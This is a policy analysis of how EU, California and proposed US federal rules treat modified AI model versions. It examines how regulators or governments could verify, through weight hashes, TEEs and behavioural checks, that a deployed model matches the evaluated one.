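The chapter allows one "model" to have many versions, for example with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. It also lets a developer skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can use Opus as the reference. Opus and Sonnet are different models, so the rule depends on comparable risk rather than identity.

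A model qualifies, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on quick benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, are no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

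The benchmark condition is a behavioural check that accepts a model that can do less than the reference, but not one that can do more. This makes sense for risks that grow with ability, since a model that knows less about pathogens is less useful to someone who wants to make them.

It makes less sense for risks that depend on which requests a model refuses. For example, quantization made Mistral 7B's replies to sensitive questions less safe. That model is far too small for the code to cover, but the same could happen to a larger one. Compression seldom raises benchmark scores, so a compressed copy will usually meet the benchmark condition even if it refuses less often. Only the condition about known differences could then exclude it, and a developer that has not tested the copy's refusals may not know they have changed.

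Benchmark scores are also noisy. Suppose two equally capable models each have a 50% chance of answering any question on a 500-question benchmark correctly. If their scores vary independently, the gap between them will be within this range 95% of the time:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx \pm 6.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

A real gain of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. The chapter tells developers to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but does not give a number. A developer that accepted only models scoring at least 5 points below the reference would reject even an exact copy of the reference about 94% of the time.

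The chapter guards against gradual drift by requiring that a reference model has gone through the full risk assessment, which a model that used the shortcut has not. Otherwise, each new model could serve as the reference for the next, and ten increases of one point, each small enough to ignore, would add up to ten points. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can still serve as a reference without that assessment if the developer knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

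The shortcut matters most to outside auditors because a similarly safe model doesn't need an independent external evaluation. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report or update the report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models.

### When a change requires a new report

The chapter also requires a developer to update the Model Report for a model already on the market if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools and more computing per reply can all be such grounds if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

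This rule covers more of the deployed system than a weights hash does. The report must include the system prompt and describe the versions on the market, and each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes. But a developer has five business days to give the AI Office an updated report after approving it internally. That is too slow for a failure like Grok's in July 2025, which was over within a day.

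The chapter also requires developers to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because it shows most clearly what the model can do. Evaluators will therefore often test a version that differs from the one users get. If an auditor hashes the weights of the tested version and later those of the served model, the hashes might well differ even if the developer has done nothing wrong. The auditor needs a record of how the two versions relate, such as the signed pair of hashes that Schnabl and colleagues propose for quantized copies.

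### California leaves the threshold to the developer

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

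The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a change is substantial. Developers can therefore adapt the threshold as the technology changes, and outsiders can read it and object if it is too lax. But two companies can also set different thresholds, so that only one has to report a change that both have made.

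A company could also reasonably choose a threshold that excludes changes many users would care about. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company might decide, for example, that a shift in how its model responds to delusional users, like the one in gpt-5-chat-latest, doesn't affect catastrophic risk and needs no report.

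The report would be little help in identifying a model. It must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to include a version number or a hash, or say which version the evaluators tested, though o3 and Claude Opus 4 both changed between outside testing and release.

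SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knowingly described tests of one model as tests of another could break this rule. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect a company whose routing software sent requests to the wrong model by mistake.

### Three changes under three sets of rules

The table shows how each set of rules applies to a new system prompt, a quantized copy and further fine-tuning. The last column shows what an auditor would find by comparing hashes of the weights.

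| Change | EU AI Act, high-risk system | EU code of practice | SB 53 | Weights hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | New report if it materially undermines the safety case | Developer decides | Same |
| Quantized copy | Same test | Same test, but the copy may qualify as "similarly safe" | Developer decides | Different, if the provider saves a new file |
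| Further fine-tuning | Same test, with an exemption for learning planned in advance | Same test, with "further post-training" as a named example | Developer decides | Different |

A weights hash and the legal tests differ most on the system prompt, which the hash leaves out. Under the EU rules, the effect of a new prompt matters, not where the change was made. SB 53 is harder to apply because it defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", but defines model weights separately. A developer could argue either way about whether a new prompt modifies the model.

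A quantized copy of a model always has a new hash, but the EU rules require nothing new unless the effects of quantization are material. This saves developers from repeating an assessment for every harmless conversion. But someone has to measure the effects first, usually the developer, who saves time and money if it finds none.

The law is most explicit about fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning and for the original training run together towards the $10^{26}$ threshold. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, fine-tuning often produced a detectable change with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model.

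### Bills that would let the US government block a model

If a government can approve or block a model, it matters even more whether the approved model is the one in use. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By early December there were three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

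| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |

It is unclear from the published summaries whether any of the three would require proof that the served model is the approved one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties in the SAFE AI Act, but does not mention such proof. Jacobs says in it that the bill would ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise",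 but without a check on the served model, safety would still depend on the company's promise not to swap the model.

The gap would matter most under the MONITOR Act. Suppose the regulator approves a model in March and the developer fine-tunes it in May without changing its name. The regulator needs a rule for whether the approval still applies and a way to detect the change. It could require the developer to register a hash of the approved weights and attest that the machines serving users run those weights, or to prove cryptographically that a random sample of replies came from the approved model.

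The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be in a better position than most auditors because they would work inside the company and, if the final text allowed it, could hash the weights they tested and inspect the servers. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whichever version caused the harm, including the approved one. But this liability would apply only after someone had been harmed, and most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

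### Proof between governments

Countries that sign an agreement about AI have even less reason to trust each other's declarations than a regulator has to trust a company's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could check another's claims, including how to confirm that the model a country submits for evaluation is the one it trained and uses.

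Scher and Thiergart's main method is to hash the weights and serving code inside a TEE during the evaluation and compare the result with a hash from deployment. To connect the evaluated model to its training, inspectors could repeat part of the training run and compare the hash of the resulting weights. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this proof as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years, which would be between late 2025 and late 2028.

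They also suggest a less strict method for models that change between evaluation and release. A tamper-proof history of changes could show that the released model derives from the evaluated one with only a few modifications. Failing that, inspectors could run a behavioural check by repeating the evaluation through the public endpoint and seeing whether the results are similar enough.

Two years later, the connection between evaluation and deployment is the most advanced part. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues makes this connection with TEEs, and Tinfoil already sells the deployment half as a service. For short requests, FlashProve offers a method that doesn't use TEEs.

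The connection to training is further behind. Work on exact reruns has mostly concerned inference. A training run is much longer, and a single rounding difference can change the final hash. Hardware security also falls short of what Scher and Thiergart wanted. They had in mind one government trying to deceive another, and a government that runs its own data centre has the physical access that researchers have used to defeat current TEEs. Their estimate therefore looks reasonable for companies that cooperate but too optimistic for rival states, at least if verification relies on hardware alone.

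Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors, interviews and whistleblower programmes as alternatives where the technology is inadequate. These can also uncover a model that a government never declared, which a hash comparison cannot do because it covers only the machines inspectors know about.

### Who can check today

The European Commission has the broadest powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and request access through an endpoint or other technical means, including source code. This access would allow both behavioural and identity checks. National authorities will have the main role for high-risk systems once the duties for those systems begin to apply.

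CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains that in California, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The auditor would have examined whether the company followed its own safety protocol, which might not have included checking which model it served.

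At the federal level, Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice of approving models before release. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could record hashes of the weights they test from the start, which would take almost no effort and give later auditors a record to compare against.

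No regulator appears to check routinely whether a served model is the one that was assessed. The EU code already calls for some measures that would help with such a check, though they are meant to prevent theft. Developers must keep an internal registry of every device that stores weights the public cannot download and, where appropriate, run those weights in attested TEEs. If developers added a hash of the weights to each registry entry, the AI Office could ask which weights a given server holds and compare the answer with the Model Report.
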